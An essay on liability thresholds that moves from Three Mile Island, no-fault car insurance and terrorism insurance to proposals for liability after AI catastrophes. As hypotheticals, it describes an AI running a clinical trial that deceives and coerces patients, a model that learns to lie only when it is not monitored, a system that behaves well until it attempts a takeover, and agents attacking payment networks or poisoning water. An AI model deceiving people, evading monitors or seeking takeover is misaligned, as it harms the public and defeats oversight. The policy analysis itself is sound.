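The NRC announced its inquiry in July. A staff panel gathered the data, held a hearing in Harrisburg at which seven people spoke, and reported on 31 December. NRC's *Determination* (1980) followed on 16 April, more than a year after the accident.

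The panel first defined the accident to include all releases from 28 March to 9 May. It treated any later releases, such as those during the clean-up, as separate incidents. Lawyers for the residents wanted the agency to delay a negative decision until further releases were impossible. The commissioners refused, because the clean-up could take years and Congress had wanted a quick answer.

To apply the first criterion, the panel calculated doses for three hypothetical people. The first stood wherever instruments had recorded the highest doses, though nobody was known to have been there. The second stayed outdoors at the worst spots just beyond the site throughout the releases. The third always moved immediately to wherever the radiation was strongest. The panel also added a generous margin for measurement error and did not correct for dosimeters that read too high.

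Even these upper-bound doses were about 4% to 25% of the thresholds. A separate calculation from offsite measurements put the whole-body dose at about 7% of its threshold and the skin dose at about 15%. The most exposed real person probably received about 0.075 rem, less than 0.4% of the whole-body threshold.

The residents' lawyers proposed another hypothetical person, a small child at the site boundary who stayed downwind during all 43 days of iodine releases. They claimed this child's thyroid dose could reach the threshold. The panel called it "inconceivable" that an infant had been anywhere near the boundary, and the commissioners agreed that the scenario was unrealistic.

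The panel could treat the two cases differently, even though its roaming adult was no more realistic than the child, because it used him only to show that no one exceeded the threshold. If even an impossible person stays below it, so does every real one, but an impossible child who exceeds it does not show that any real child did. The objection does show that the panel's supposed upper limit was less secure for the thyroid than for the rest of the body.

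The commissioners did not treat the numerical thresholds as rigid, and would have accepted a realistic dose estimate in the "tens of rems" even if it was slightly below them. Nothing at Three Mile Island came close to that, so the accident did not meet the first criterion and therefore failed the whole test.

### What the word "and" left out

The commissioners made no finding on damage. In July 1979 the NRC's staff had thought losses from the evacuation might reach $5 million, depending on how broadly one read the regulation. The residents were also suing over mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, which only long litigation could measure. The commissioners doubted that Congress had meant to count such losses when there was no substantial release of radiation.

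The eventual payments were much larger. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000), written by the NRC's staff director at the time, put them at more than $70 million, mostly because of the evacuation. Some of that money may have gone on expenses that don't count as damage under the regulation. But the total was more than fourteen times the $5 million minimum, so the accident very probably met the second criterion.

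The threshold was written with a sudden release in mind, one that would both injure people and contaminate land. In such a disaster, it makes little difference whether the conditions are joined by "and" or "or". It did matter at Three Mile Island, where the accident wrecked a reactor and drove people from their homes but released little radiation. The commissioners acknowledged that an even worse accident could do the same.

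An AI statute that required both physical injury and economic loss would run the same risk. If an AI agent broke into a payment network and the banks shut the network down for three days as a precaution, the shutdown could cost billions without injuring anyone.

The first criterion rightly counts doses that people could have received, so a successful evacuation doesn't help the operator escape the threshold, whereas it could under a rule that counts only actual deaths.

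### The petition

The commissioners acknowledged reservations about both their criteria and the statutory definition. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, thought the radiation levels were outdated and too lax. In July 1979, two advocacy groups, the Public Citizen Litigation Group and the Critical Mass Energy Project, had petitioned the agency on behalf of five local residents to declare the accident extraordinary and revise the criteria.

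In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives. Two would have lowered the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5 rem and replaced estimates of property damage with things officials could count quickly, such as how many people had evacuated or lost their jobs. The third would have used a single test, based on radiation or contamination, with no separate finding of damage. All three would have kept the requirement of a substantial release, which Three Mile Island had not met.

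Ten commenters took a position on whether to change the criteria, and eight opposed a change. They represented about 21 organizations, including many utilities. The two in favour were state agencies from Illinois and Mississippi.

The NRC gave the matter low priority until July 2000, when Travers recommended refusing the petition. He argued that a 5-rem threshold could make an event "extraordinary" at doses close to those that workers may lawfully receive, and that the single test would drop the finding of damage that Congress required. He also thought that experts could now estimate monetary losses accurately and promptly, which removed one of the original reasons for changing the rule. The NRC (2000) sent its refusal on 11 October, 21 years after the groups filed the petition.

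In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), the analyst James Riccio said sarcastically that the plant's neighbours with cancer would find the decision comforting. He assumed that the accident had caused the cancers, but the NRC's dose estimates give little reason to believe that. His colleague Wenonah Hauter accused the agency of being in denial since the meltdown.

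### What happened to the lawsuits

Because of the NRC's decision, the residents had to sue without the waivers. In 1978, opponents of the liability cap had told the Supreme Court that the waivers were "an idle gesture" because courts would probably hold nuclear operators strictly liable anyway. The courts in the Three Mile Island cases did not apply strict liability.

The commissioners had expected the court in Harrisburg to apply state tort law. In 1988 Congress made every suit over a nuclear incident a federal case, whether or not the incident was extraordinary, but told judges to keep using state law where it was consistent with the Act. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC's safety regulations, not Pennsylvania's ordinary duty of care, set the standard, so the residents would have to show that the operator had fallen short of those regulations. *Regulating the Standard of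 Care Owed to the Public During an Emergency* (1995) describes how about two thousand claims foundered while judges tried to derive a standard from the regulations. If the NRC had declared the accident extraordinary in 1980, the dispute over the standard would have been unnecessary because the operator's care would not have been at issue.

The residents won a ruling in 1995 that they could still seek punitive damages. But in 1996 the trial judge dismissed the claims for lack of evidence that the radiation had caused their illnesses. In 1999 an appeals court upheld the dismissal for the ten residents whose cases had gone first. It let the others continue, though none seems to have won damages at trial. The waivers would have spared the residents years of argument over fault, but they probably wouldn't have changed the result.

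Claimants who fail to meet a threshold can sometimes still recover compensation. Neighbours of Rocky Flats, a former nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, couldn't prove a "nuclear incident", the Act's basic condition. In 2015 an appeals court let them use state nuisance law instead, and the case settled for about $375 million. Another court has since called that ruling unique, according to Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021).

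### Whether to keep the threshold

In *Abolishing the "Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence" Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, Tousley (1981) examined the threshold in light of its purpose and concluded that Congress should abolish it. The insurers' fear of nuisance suits is a weak reason for keeping it, because someone who sues over a trivial leak must still prove an injury and its cause, and will usually fail. The threshold matters more to a claimant who can prove that a modest accident hurt her but can't prove that anyone was careless.

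The threshold's defenders reply that ordinary law is adequate for ordinary accidents and that even weak suits cost money to defend. A utility official warned the NRC that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make coverage hard to obtain.

There is also a case for keeping the criteria objective. The commissioners argued in 1980 that measurable criteria let officials decide soon after an accident, so that victims can recover compensation sooner, and that unlimited discretion would expose the agency to the charge of ignoring its own rules. Their own decision took more than a year, but the dose thresholds did little to delay it, since the staff could see by July 1979 that radiation had been far below them. The damage criterion was much harder to apply, which supports the 1985 idea of counting evacuees instead of estimating losses.

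Objective numerical thresholds are less useful if an official has to predict the disaster. Until 1988 the Department of Energy routinely indemnified its contractors only if it found a risk of at least $60 million in nuclear damage. The contractors' group, whose members benefit from the indemnity, recalls that making that finding was often politically difficult, presumably because it meant telling the public that a project could cause a disaster. Congress dropped the test and made the indemnity mandatory.

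The NRC seems never to have declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Its papers on the subject from 1979 to 2000 name no example, though none rules one out. Travers wrote of such an event happening "again", but this was probably a slip.

The agency has since shown little interest in changing the threshold. Its chairman told Congress in NRC's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) that the Act needed only modest changes, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) found no recommendation to repeal or modify any specific provision. The regulation still contains the drafters' assurance that serious damage is "extremely unlikely" without a large release.

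## 1970s to 2020s: injury and dollar thresholds in motor and terrorism insurance

Car accidents provide much more evidence than nuclear accidents about how people behave near a legal threshold, because so few nuclear accidents have come close to the Price-Anderson threshold. Since the 1970s, some American states have let people injured on the road sue for pain and suffering only if their injuries are serious enough, and insurers have records of a great many claims on both sides of that threshold.

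Massachusetts passed the first of these "no-fault" laws in 1970. Before that, an injured person had to sue the other driver for negligence, which was slow and expensive. Under no-fault, her own insurer pays her medical bills and part of her lost wages, whoever caused the crash. In exchange, she gives up the right to sue over injuries too minor to meet a threshold. *Pricing Auto No-Fault and Bodily Injury Liability Coverages* (Weisberg and Derrig, 1993) explains that the threshold was supposed to reduce legal costs and end payments for pain and suffering in small cases. It triggers liability because a careless driver owes compensation for pain and suffering only if the injury meets it.

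### Dollars or descriptions

A dollar threshold depends on the claimant's medical bills. In Massachusetts, "reasonable and necessary" medical expenses must exceed $2,000, according to *What Is the $2,000 Medical Threshold in Worcester Auto Cases?*, a page by the law firm Ballin & Associates. A few serious injuries, such as a fracture or the loss of sight, qualify regardless of the cost of treatment.

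A verbal threshold describes the injury instead. New York's list includes death, dismemberment, fractures, permanent loss of the use of an organ, and an injury that keeps someone from nearly all her usual activities for at least 90 of the 180 days after the accident. Michigan requires death, permanent serious disfigurement or "serious impairment of body function". Of the fourteen states that had no-fault for all drivers in 1990, Weisberg and Derrig count eight with dollar thresholds and three with verbal ones (New York, Michigan and Florida). The other three let drivers choose between no-fault and the older system.

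Dollar thresholds are easy to apply because they only require adding up bills, but the patient and her doctor have a good deal of control over the total. Suppose the threshold is $2,000 and a driver with a sore neck has $1,400 in physiotherapy bills. Six more sessions at $120 each take her past the threshold. Her own insurer pays for them, and she can now claim perhaps several thousand dollars for pain. She can do this without lying, because an X-ray can't show whether a sprained neck needs twelve sessions or eighteen.

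Jeffrey O'Connell, one of the inventors of no-fault insurance, and Robert Joost argued that thresholds encourage victims to inflate their claims. In their view, raising a dollar threshold could make the problem worse, because people would pad their bills further to reach it.

Claimants also pad their bills where there is no threshold, because settlements for pain and suffering roughly follow the size of the medical bills. NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, cites an industry estimate that 18 to 27 percent of injury claims against other drivers contain apparent fraud or padding. Insurers have an interest in a high estimate, and because this one covers claims in general, it doesn't show how much padding a threshold adds.

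### Massachusetts before and after 1989

The Massachusetts threshold was originally $500. Using surveys of insurers' closed claims, Weisberg and Derrig report how many people receiving no-fault benefits had injuries that also qualified them to sue.

| | 1977 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 26% | 54% |
| Countrywide | 24% | 40% |

Inflation, rather than padding, could explain much of the rise in the Massachusetts figures. American medical prices more than doubled over that decade, so treatment that cost about $220 in 1977 cost about $500 by 1987. A patient could cross the threshold in 1987 with the same treatment that would have left her well short of it in 1977.

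However, claimants' behaviour was changing too. Between 1984 and 1989, the cost of injury claims in no-fault states grew by nearly nine percent a year, while property damage claims fell by about two percent a year. The fall in property claims suggests that people were having fewer crashes, which makes the rise in injury costs odd. The economists Cummins and Tennyson, who reported these figures, blamed a growing willingness to claim for slight injuries or none at all. But costs grew even faster, at eleven percent a year, in states that had kept the older system, so thresholds can't be the main cause.

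For accidents from 1989 onwards, Massachusetts raised the threshold to $2,000 and the maximum no-fault benefit from $2,000 to $8,000. The benefit increase complicates any comparison of claims before and after the change, because more generous benefits encourage people to get more treatment even if they never intend to sue.

After examining individual Massachusetts claim files, Weisberg and Derrig warned actuaries against pricing a new threshold from insurers' totals alone. An actuary who assumes the same accidents will produce the same bills under a new rule will misprice it. Their method therefore models claimants' behaviour, including how much treatment they seek and whether they claim against the other driver.

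Longer-run evidence doesn't support the prediction that a higher threshold would make matters worse overall. Derrig and Tennyson (2011) found that the gap between claim costs in Massachusetts and elsewhere narrowed during the 1990s. They were mainly studying another cause of high costs, a system of state-set premiums under which some drivers subsidised others. The state had also set up an insurance fraud bureau in 1991, so the threshold may have contributed little to the narrowing. The gap could have narrowed even if many claimants were padding their bills to reach $2,000.

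That figure still applies. Inflation has cut its value by more than half since 1989, much as it has eroded the dollar amounts in the nuclear regulation.

### Which thresholds held up

Early evidence suggested that even low thresholds worked. In *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, Hammitt and Rolph (1985) used insurance claims data to estimate the effect of several states' rules. They called thresholds "surprisingly effective" and found that modest ones, many of which required only a few hundred dollars of medical bills, halved the number of people who won compensation from another driver.

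A later RAND study looked for padding more directly. Its summary, *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, separates "hard" injuries such as fractures, which a doctor can verify, from "soft" ones such as sprains. The researchers assumed that nearly all hard-injury claims were genuine. If one state has many more soft claims per hard claim than another, some of the extra ones are probably padded or invented, since crashes should produce roughly the same mix of injuries everywhere.

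The researchers used Michigan and New York as their baseline because a sprain there rarely crosses the verbal threshold, so claimants gain little by exaggerating it. Ten of the eleven states with dollar thresholds had a higher ratio of soft to hard claims than this baseline, but all eleven were towards the lower end of the national range. The highest ratios were mostly in states with no threshold, where even a small medical bill can lead to a payment for pain.

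On this evidence, a dollar threshold allows padding but may still be better than no threshold. The study can't show that verbal thresholds eliminate padding, because it assumes claims in Michigan and New York are largely honest.

Other research also favours the strict verbal thresholds in Michigan and New York. Weisberg and Derrig report that both states achieved significant savings on injury claims, whereas premiums in dollar-threshold states were generally higher than in states without no-fault. Florida's verbal threshold proved fairly easy to circumvent. One likely reason is that Florida accepts a permanent injury "within a reasonable degree of medical probability", which a willing doctor can certify for a sore neck. A verbal threshold therefore resists padding only if its wording excludes unverifiable injuries.

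A state can have an effective threshold and still have expensive insurance, because premiums also reflect traffic, hospital prices and the size of no-fault benefits. Opponents of no-fault point to New York, which Consumer Watchdog's *Failed Experiment* ranks as having the fifth most expensive car liability insurance in the country in 1995, despite its model threshold.

Verbal thresholds have their own drawback because judges must interpret them. In 2004 Michigan's highest court read "serious impairment" narrowly, which shut out many claimants. It overruled that decision in 2010, so the legal test for which injuries qualified had changed twice in six years, though the injuries themselves presumably had not changed much.

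RAND returned to the subject in 2010 and found that injury costs under no-fault were 12 percent higher than under the older system in 1987 and 73 percent higher in 2004 (Insurance Journal 2010). RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes the growth mainly to medical costs. It also finds that the two systems had become more alike in several respects, including excess claiming and payments for pain and suffering.

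The 73 percent figure is weak evidence about thresholds, though it does count against no-fault. No-fault insurers pay for treatment whether or not the patient sues, so rising medical prices and generous benefits could produce the same gap. James Anderson, the lead author, said more research was needed to establish exactly why medical costs had grown so much, according to Colodny Fass' *No-Fault Automobile Insurance’s Fall from Popularity Caused by Increased Medical Costs*.

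### Terrorism insurance: two thresholds and an official

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers almost completely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses this cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. An attack must cross two thresholds before any federal money is available.

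First, the Treasury Secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous, and individuals must have committed it to coerce the American public or government. The Secretary can't certify an act that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses. As with the nuclear determination, no court can review the decision.

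The second threshold, which insurers call the programme trigger, controls federal spending and has no effect on anyone's liability. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a calendar year. Even then, each insurer bears a large deductible, and the government covers 80 percent of losses above it. If a bomb caused $60 million of insured losses, the Secretary could certify it, but insurers would pay the whole amount unless other certified attacks that year brought the total above $200 million.

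Certification can matter to a business even when no federal money is at stake. A café owner who turned down terrorism cover may have an ordinary policy that excludes certified acts. If a bomb breaks her windows and the Secretary certifies the attack, her insurer can refuse the claim.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

This became a practical question in April 2013, when two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. They killed three people and injured more than 260, and the police closed the surrounding streets to business for over a week. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror. The Treasury never certified it but seems never to have formally ruled out doing so, which left businesses and their insurers unsure whether it would.

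The insured losses appear to have stayed below the $5 million minimum despite the many victims, because the bombs did limited damage to buildings and TRIA doesn't count payments by health or life insurers. An attack that mainly harms people can easily fall below a threshold based on property and casualty losses.

*Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) confirms that no event has ever been certified under TRIA. The Act therefore offers no evidence about whether claimants would inflate their losses to reach $200 million. However, the Boston Marathon bombing shows that an official threshold can leave people uncertain about their rights even when everyone agrees on what happened.

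The programme expires at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension on 28 September. The two chambers must still agree on a single text. Their bills "differ on key thresholds", according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) describes changes in the House bill that would reduce the uncertainty that followed Boston. The Treasury would have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting the certification process, and could announce that it was not considering an event for certification. The minimum for certification would rise to $10 million for acts from 2029 onwards. An earlier version also required a final decision within 90 days of the notice, according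 to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (2026). APPA (2026), the association of publicly owned power companies, reports that the House loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request.

### From sore necks to mass harm

A driver can inflate her own claim enough to pass a dollar threshold, but nobody can fabricate a hundred deaths. Victims of an AI disaster also have a less direct incentive to exaggerate, because no individual victim can do much to change the total. In motor insurance, the driver knows the dollar threshold, her doctor has seen many patients in the same position, and her lawyer has a standard way of handling the case. Catastrophes are too rare for such routines to develop.

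The parties can still dispute which deaths count. After Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, the official death toll stayed at 64 for months. The government raised it to 2,975 in August 2018, after researchers compared the number of deaths with the number expected without the storm. If an AI agent had caused a similar blackout, the first count would have exceeded a threshold of 50 deaths but not one of 100, and the second would have exceeded both. The higher figure is probably much closer to the truth, but it is a statistical estimate, and a defendant could object that it doesn't identify who died because of the blackout.

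Injuries are easier to exaggerate than deaths. Florida's experience suggests that if a statute counts serious injuries towards its threshold, it should exclude conditions that doctors can't verify.

Property losses raise the problem most similar to the one in motor insurance. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack does $900 million of real damage to 20,000 businesses. If they overstate their losses by 12 percent on average, the claimed total passes a $1 billion threshold. This could happen even if none of them knew about the threshold, since each has its own reasons to claim more. A court would have to examine thousands of claims to find out whether the special rule applied.

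The parties would also dispute aggregation, meaning whether losses count as one event or several. After the destruction of the World Trade Center, its leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, argued that two planes meant two insured events, which would have doubled his cover of about $3.5 billion. In 2004, one jury found that the attacks were one event under some insurers' policies, and another found that they were two under those of nine other insurers. The verdicts differed because the policies were worded differently. Under an AI statute that requires a "single incident", the defendant would argue for the higher number of events.

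In a motor claim, the injured person holds the medical bills that determine whether she crosses the threshold. After an AI disaster, the developer is more likely to hold the decisive evidence, such as logs showing whether two failures had the same cause. Studies of motor insurance mostly concern exaggeration by claimants, so they are a poor guide to how a defendant who holds the evidence would behave.

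## 2023 to 2024: the first arguments about thresholds for AI liability

No AI system had caused a catastrophe when legal scholars began to debate liability for one in 2023 and 2024. They had no claims records like those of motor insurers, so they argued from economic theory and the experience of older industries. Most of them started from the problem that a company can't pay out more than it has.

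### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Its victims then lose part of their compensation, and the company has too little reason to prevent the accident because someone else will bear part of the loss. Weil, writing in Noema magazine, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll could be even higher.

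To illustrate how this affects the choice of threshold, suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion and its model creates three separate risks each year.

| Yearly chance | Harm | Expected harm per year | Expected payment if strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| 0.01% | $200 billion | $20 million | $5 million |
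| Total | | $24 million | $9 million |

Each expected figure is an amount multiplied by its probability. The developer's expected payment is far less than the expected harm, because it would pay $50 billion for the worst event instead of $200 billion.

If strict liability applied only to harm of at least $1 billion, with no other liability below that, the developer would expect to pay $7 million a year. If it applied only to harm below $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $2 million. On these numbers, a trigger at $1 billion loses little deterrence, while a shield at the same point loses most of it. Even strict liability for all harm would leave $15 million a year that nobody can collect.

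The shortfall also distorts the developer's choice of precautions. Suppose the developer could spend $4 million a year to halve the size of the worst event, from $200 billion to $100 billion. That would save society $10 million a year but save the developer nothing, since it goes bankrupt either way. Halving the chance of the event instead would save the developer $2.5 million a year, which is still less than the $4 million it would spend.

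Nobody knows the real probabilities, especially for the largest event, which accounts for most of the total. The model assumes that victims always sue and win. It leaves out insurance, damage to reputation, the benefits of the AI model, executives' own wish to survive, and negligence law, which would normally still apply below a trigger. The ranking could reverse if small accidents caused most of the expected harm, because a $1 billion trigger would then remove most of the deterrence.

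### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer ran the risk of a much larger one.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The system's makers presumably wouldn't have used it unless they thought it would behave. They were lucky that its misbehavior harmed a few hundred people at most, since they couldn't have been sure beforehand that the harm would be so limited.

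In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil says that the scheme covers harm for which nobody could collect damages in practice, whether because everyone is dead, the courts have stopped working, or the sum is too large to insure. He isn't sure how large a sum can be insured. He believes that existing policies stop at around $10 billion, although his paper assumed $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and let a developer raise it by proving that it could buy more cover.

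Weil's forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each claimant would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the claimant's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm, from the developer's conduct, for which nobody could collect damages.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm for which people can collect damages.
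- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this claimant's injury. It measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce the larger risk.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the harms that people can sue for.

When precautions halve the claimant's expected injury, the elasticity is 1 if they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth.

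Suppose that N is $2 billion, CT is $100 million and the average elasticity is 0.5. A patient whom the system deceived has an injury worth $500,000. That is 0.5 percent of the compensable harm, so her award would be $10 million before the adjustment for elasticity. Training the system not to deceive people would probably make it safer in general, so a court might put her elasticity at 0.8 and award $16 million. Another patient has an equally costly injury because the system misprinted a label. Better proofreading would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so his elasticity might be 0.1 and his award $2 million.

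The result depends on whether CT means the harm the developer should have expected or the harm that occurred. The post uses both descriptions. If the trial had a one in ten chance of causing that $100 million of harm, the expected harm was $10 million, and the punitive damages would total $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The higher total is the right one for deterrence, since the developer pays nothing in the other nine cases, but it is much harder to collect.

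Estimating N is harder than the arithmetic. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it and the chance that a capable model would do so. Adding up the results gives a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some of the ways. They would also have to ignore the accident and ask what a reasonable developer should have believed when it trained or released the model.

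Experts disagree so much about AI risk that juries could award very different damages. Weil told AXRP that this would be tolerable as long as the awards weren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That may be too optimistic if a company only ever faces one or two such verdicts.

Even a tiny chance of extinction implies enormous damages. Filan mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to $80 billion in expected harm, eight times the largest insurance policies that Weil mentions. Courts tend to use somewhat lower values, but on this arithmetic the scheme runs into the judgment-proof problem again well before the risk looks alarming to an ordinary person.

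The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a simpler formula, called "foom liability", in 2023. It multiplies damages by a fixed factor for each danger sign present from a checklist, such as the system improving itself. With a factor of two, five signs would mean 32 times the damages. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the signs aren't yes-or-no matters and that nothing justifies weighting them equally. He accepts that a legislature could enact a simple formula if someone found a good one.

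American law would have to change before courts could use either formula. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The deceived patient's punitive award would be 32 times her compensatory damages. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape payment, whether or not anyone was reckless. Courts didn't adopt that idea, and Weil doubts they will adopt his. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, and he thinks a clear statute might also ease the constitutional problem by warning developers in advance.

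### Why the scheme needs small cases

A high harm threshold would undermine this proposal. In the hypothetical example, $15 million of expected harm goes uncompensated each year. Suppose a court could account for all of it through punitive damages in the $200 million accident. Because that accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would be $1.5 billion. The developer can pay that amount and could probably insure against it.

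If a statute allowed such damages only in accidents of at least $1 billion, the court would have to wait for the $2 billion accident and add $15 billion to the award. The developer could still pay, but it would need more than the $10 billion of cover that Weil thinks insurers offer, and such a case would arise only about once in a thousand years. With a $5 billion threshold, the scheme would collect nothing, because the only accident above it already bankrupts the developer.

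Weil's proposal sets a threshold based on how the harm occurred. A claimant must show that her injury came from the kind of failure that could also cause a catastrophe. One death from deliberate deception by an AI system might meet this condition, even though fifty deaths from an ordinary dosing error might not.

Weil acknowledges that this condition creates a perverse incentive, because developers could avoid lawsuits by eliminating small failures without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer might penalise its model whenever a monitor catches it lying. The lawsuits would stop whether the model learned to be honest or learned to lie only when it isn't monitored.

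If a developer halves the small harms but leaves the large risk unchanged, it expects to pay the same punitive damages as before, because N stays the same and each remaining claimant receives a larger share. But if it eliminates the small harms altogether, no claimant is left and it pays nothing. The formula therefore rewards a developer for suppressing the last of the small harms that warn of a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe remains just as likely.

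A developer can also suppress the evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it keeps no log of what users do with it. The victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Strict liability does nothing to discourage this, but negligence law at least lets a jury ask whether publishing the model was reasonable.

Some catastrophes may not have smaller precursors. A system that can plan a takeover might also see why it should behave well until it attempts one. Weil says his scheme would deter such cases poorly and that they would need other policies. He is less worried about how many warning cases there are, since developers only have to expect that they will probably face one.

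### Critical AI Occurrences

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) considered catastrophes that are still insurable. Drawing on nuclear law, he proposed a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences" (CAIOs), which are events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them.

Liability for a CAIO would be strict, exclusive and limited. The developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm. Because liability would be exclusive, victims could claim only against the developer. In the earlier hospital case, where an agent attacked the grid and neglected backup generators then failed, the families couldn't sue the hospital group over the generators if the event counted as a CAIO. The developer's total liability would be capped. A CAIO rule would therefore make the developer liable up to the cap, while protecting it from liability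 above the cap and everyone else from any liability.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above the developer's own means, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase the money available. He doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would just do less. If Weil is right about existing policies, though, insurers would have to offer about twenty times as much cover as they do now to reach that figure. Trout expects them to pool their capacity and would leave strictly uninsurable risks to the government.

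He wants the insurance to be compulsory partly because the developers that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium forces them to pay for it before anything goes wrong. Compulsory cover also stops the safest companies from dropping out and leaving insurers with the worst risks.

Above all, he hopes that insurers will act as regulators. They have no long record of AI disasters for setting premiums, so they would have to study how a disaster could happen and inspect the developers. He cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that members of a large nuclear insurance mutual must join. After a utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors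 visit similar plants year after year, while an AI insurer would cover a few companies whose products change every few months.

Trout only sketches what would count as a CAIO. The criteria might include monetary thresholds, particular technical failures, kinds of threat such as biological weapons, and the people or objects affected, such as critical infrastructure. He doesn't say whether an event must meet one criterion or several, and the outcome at Three Mile Island depended on that question.

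### Who decides what nearly happened

A CAIO rule covers near misses, so a reckless developer doesn't escape liability just because it was lucky, as it could under a rule that counts deaths. But someone has to decide what "easily could have" happened, and Trout doesn't say who.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a water utility raises the dose of a treatment chemical to a dangerous level. An engineer notices and stops the supply after thirty people have fallen ill. Within another six hours, the water would have reached two million people. Whether they "easily could have" been poisoned depends on why the engineer was there. If she was there by chance, it was a near miss. But if the developer had required someone to check every change in dosage, a rule that treats the event as a near catastrophe would punish a developer whose safeguard worked as intended.

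A jury would decide whether an event qualified years after it happened, and insurers might not know until then whether their policy applied. A government agency might be quicker, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than a year to decide on Three Mile Island. Insurers would know a lot about the developer, but they would have to pay if they found that the event qualified. Leaving the decision to developers would be worse than leaving it to insurers.

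An agency with access to the developer's logs seems the best choice, provided that the statute specifies what it should measure. The nuclear criteria show that a test of what could have happened can be fairly objective, since they count radiation doses that people could have received. An AI equivalent might measure how many people a compromised system served, or how many independent safeguards could still have prevented a disaster after the failure. It would be much harder to write such a test for a model that tried to deceive its supervisors.

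The near-miss clause also wouldn't cover near misses that hurt nobody. It would spare the thirty who fell ill the need to prove carelessness, but if the engineer had stopped the water before anyone drank it, nobody would have a claim for injury. To cover those cases, a legislature would need another tool, such as fines, a duty to report or higher premiums.

Making liability depend on near misses could lead developers to hide them, unless the law punished concealment more heavily than the near miss itself. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a database run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

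### Thresholds based on the model

Other proposals base liability on the model rather than the accident. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Liability would also be joint and several, which means a victim could recover the whole amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. Executives would be criminally liable in some cases.

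A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe enough in other ways. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so the ordinary fault-based rules would apply. Strict liability might apply to the hospital agent from the first death. If the hospital group had instead used a program that could only trade electricity, and it had caused the same blackout, the families would have to prove fault.

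A capability threshold has an advantage over a count of deaths because a developer can know before release which rule will apply. It also keeps small accidents under the strict rule, as Weil's plan requires. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a graduated version in his plan, with insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

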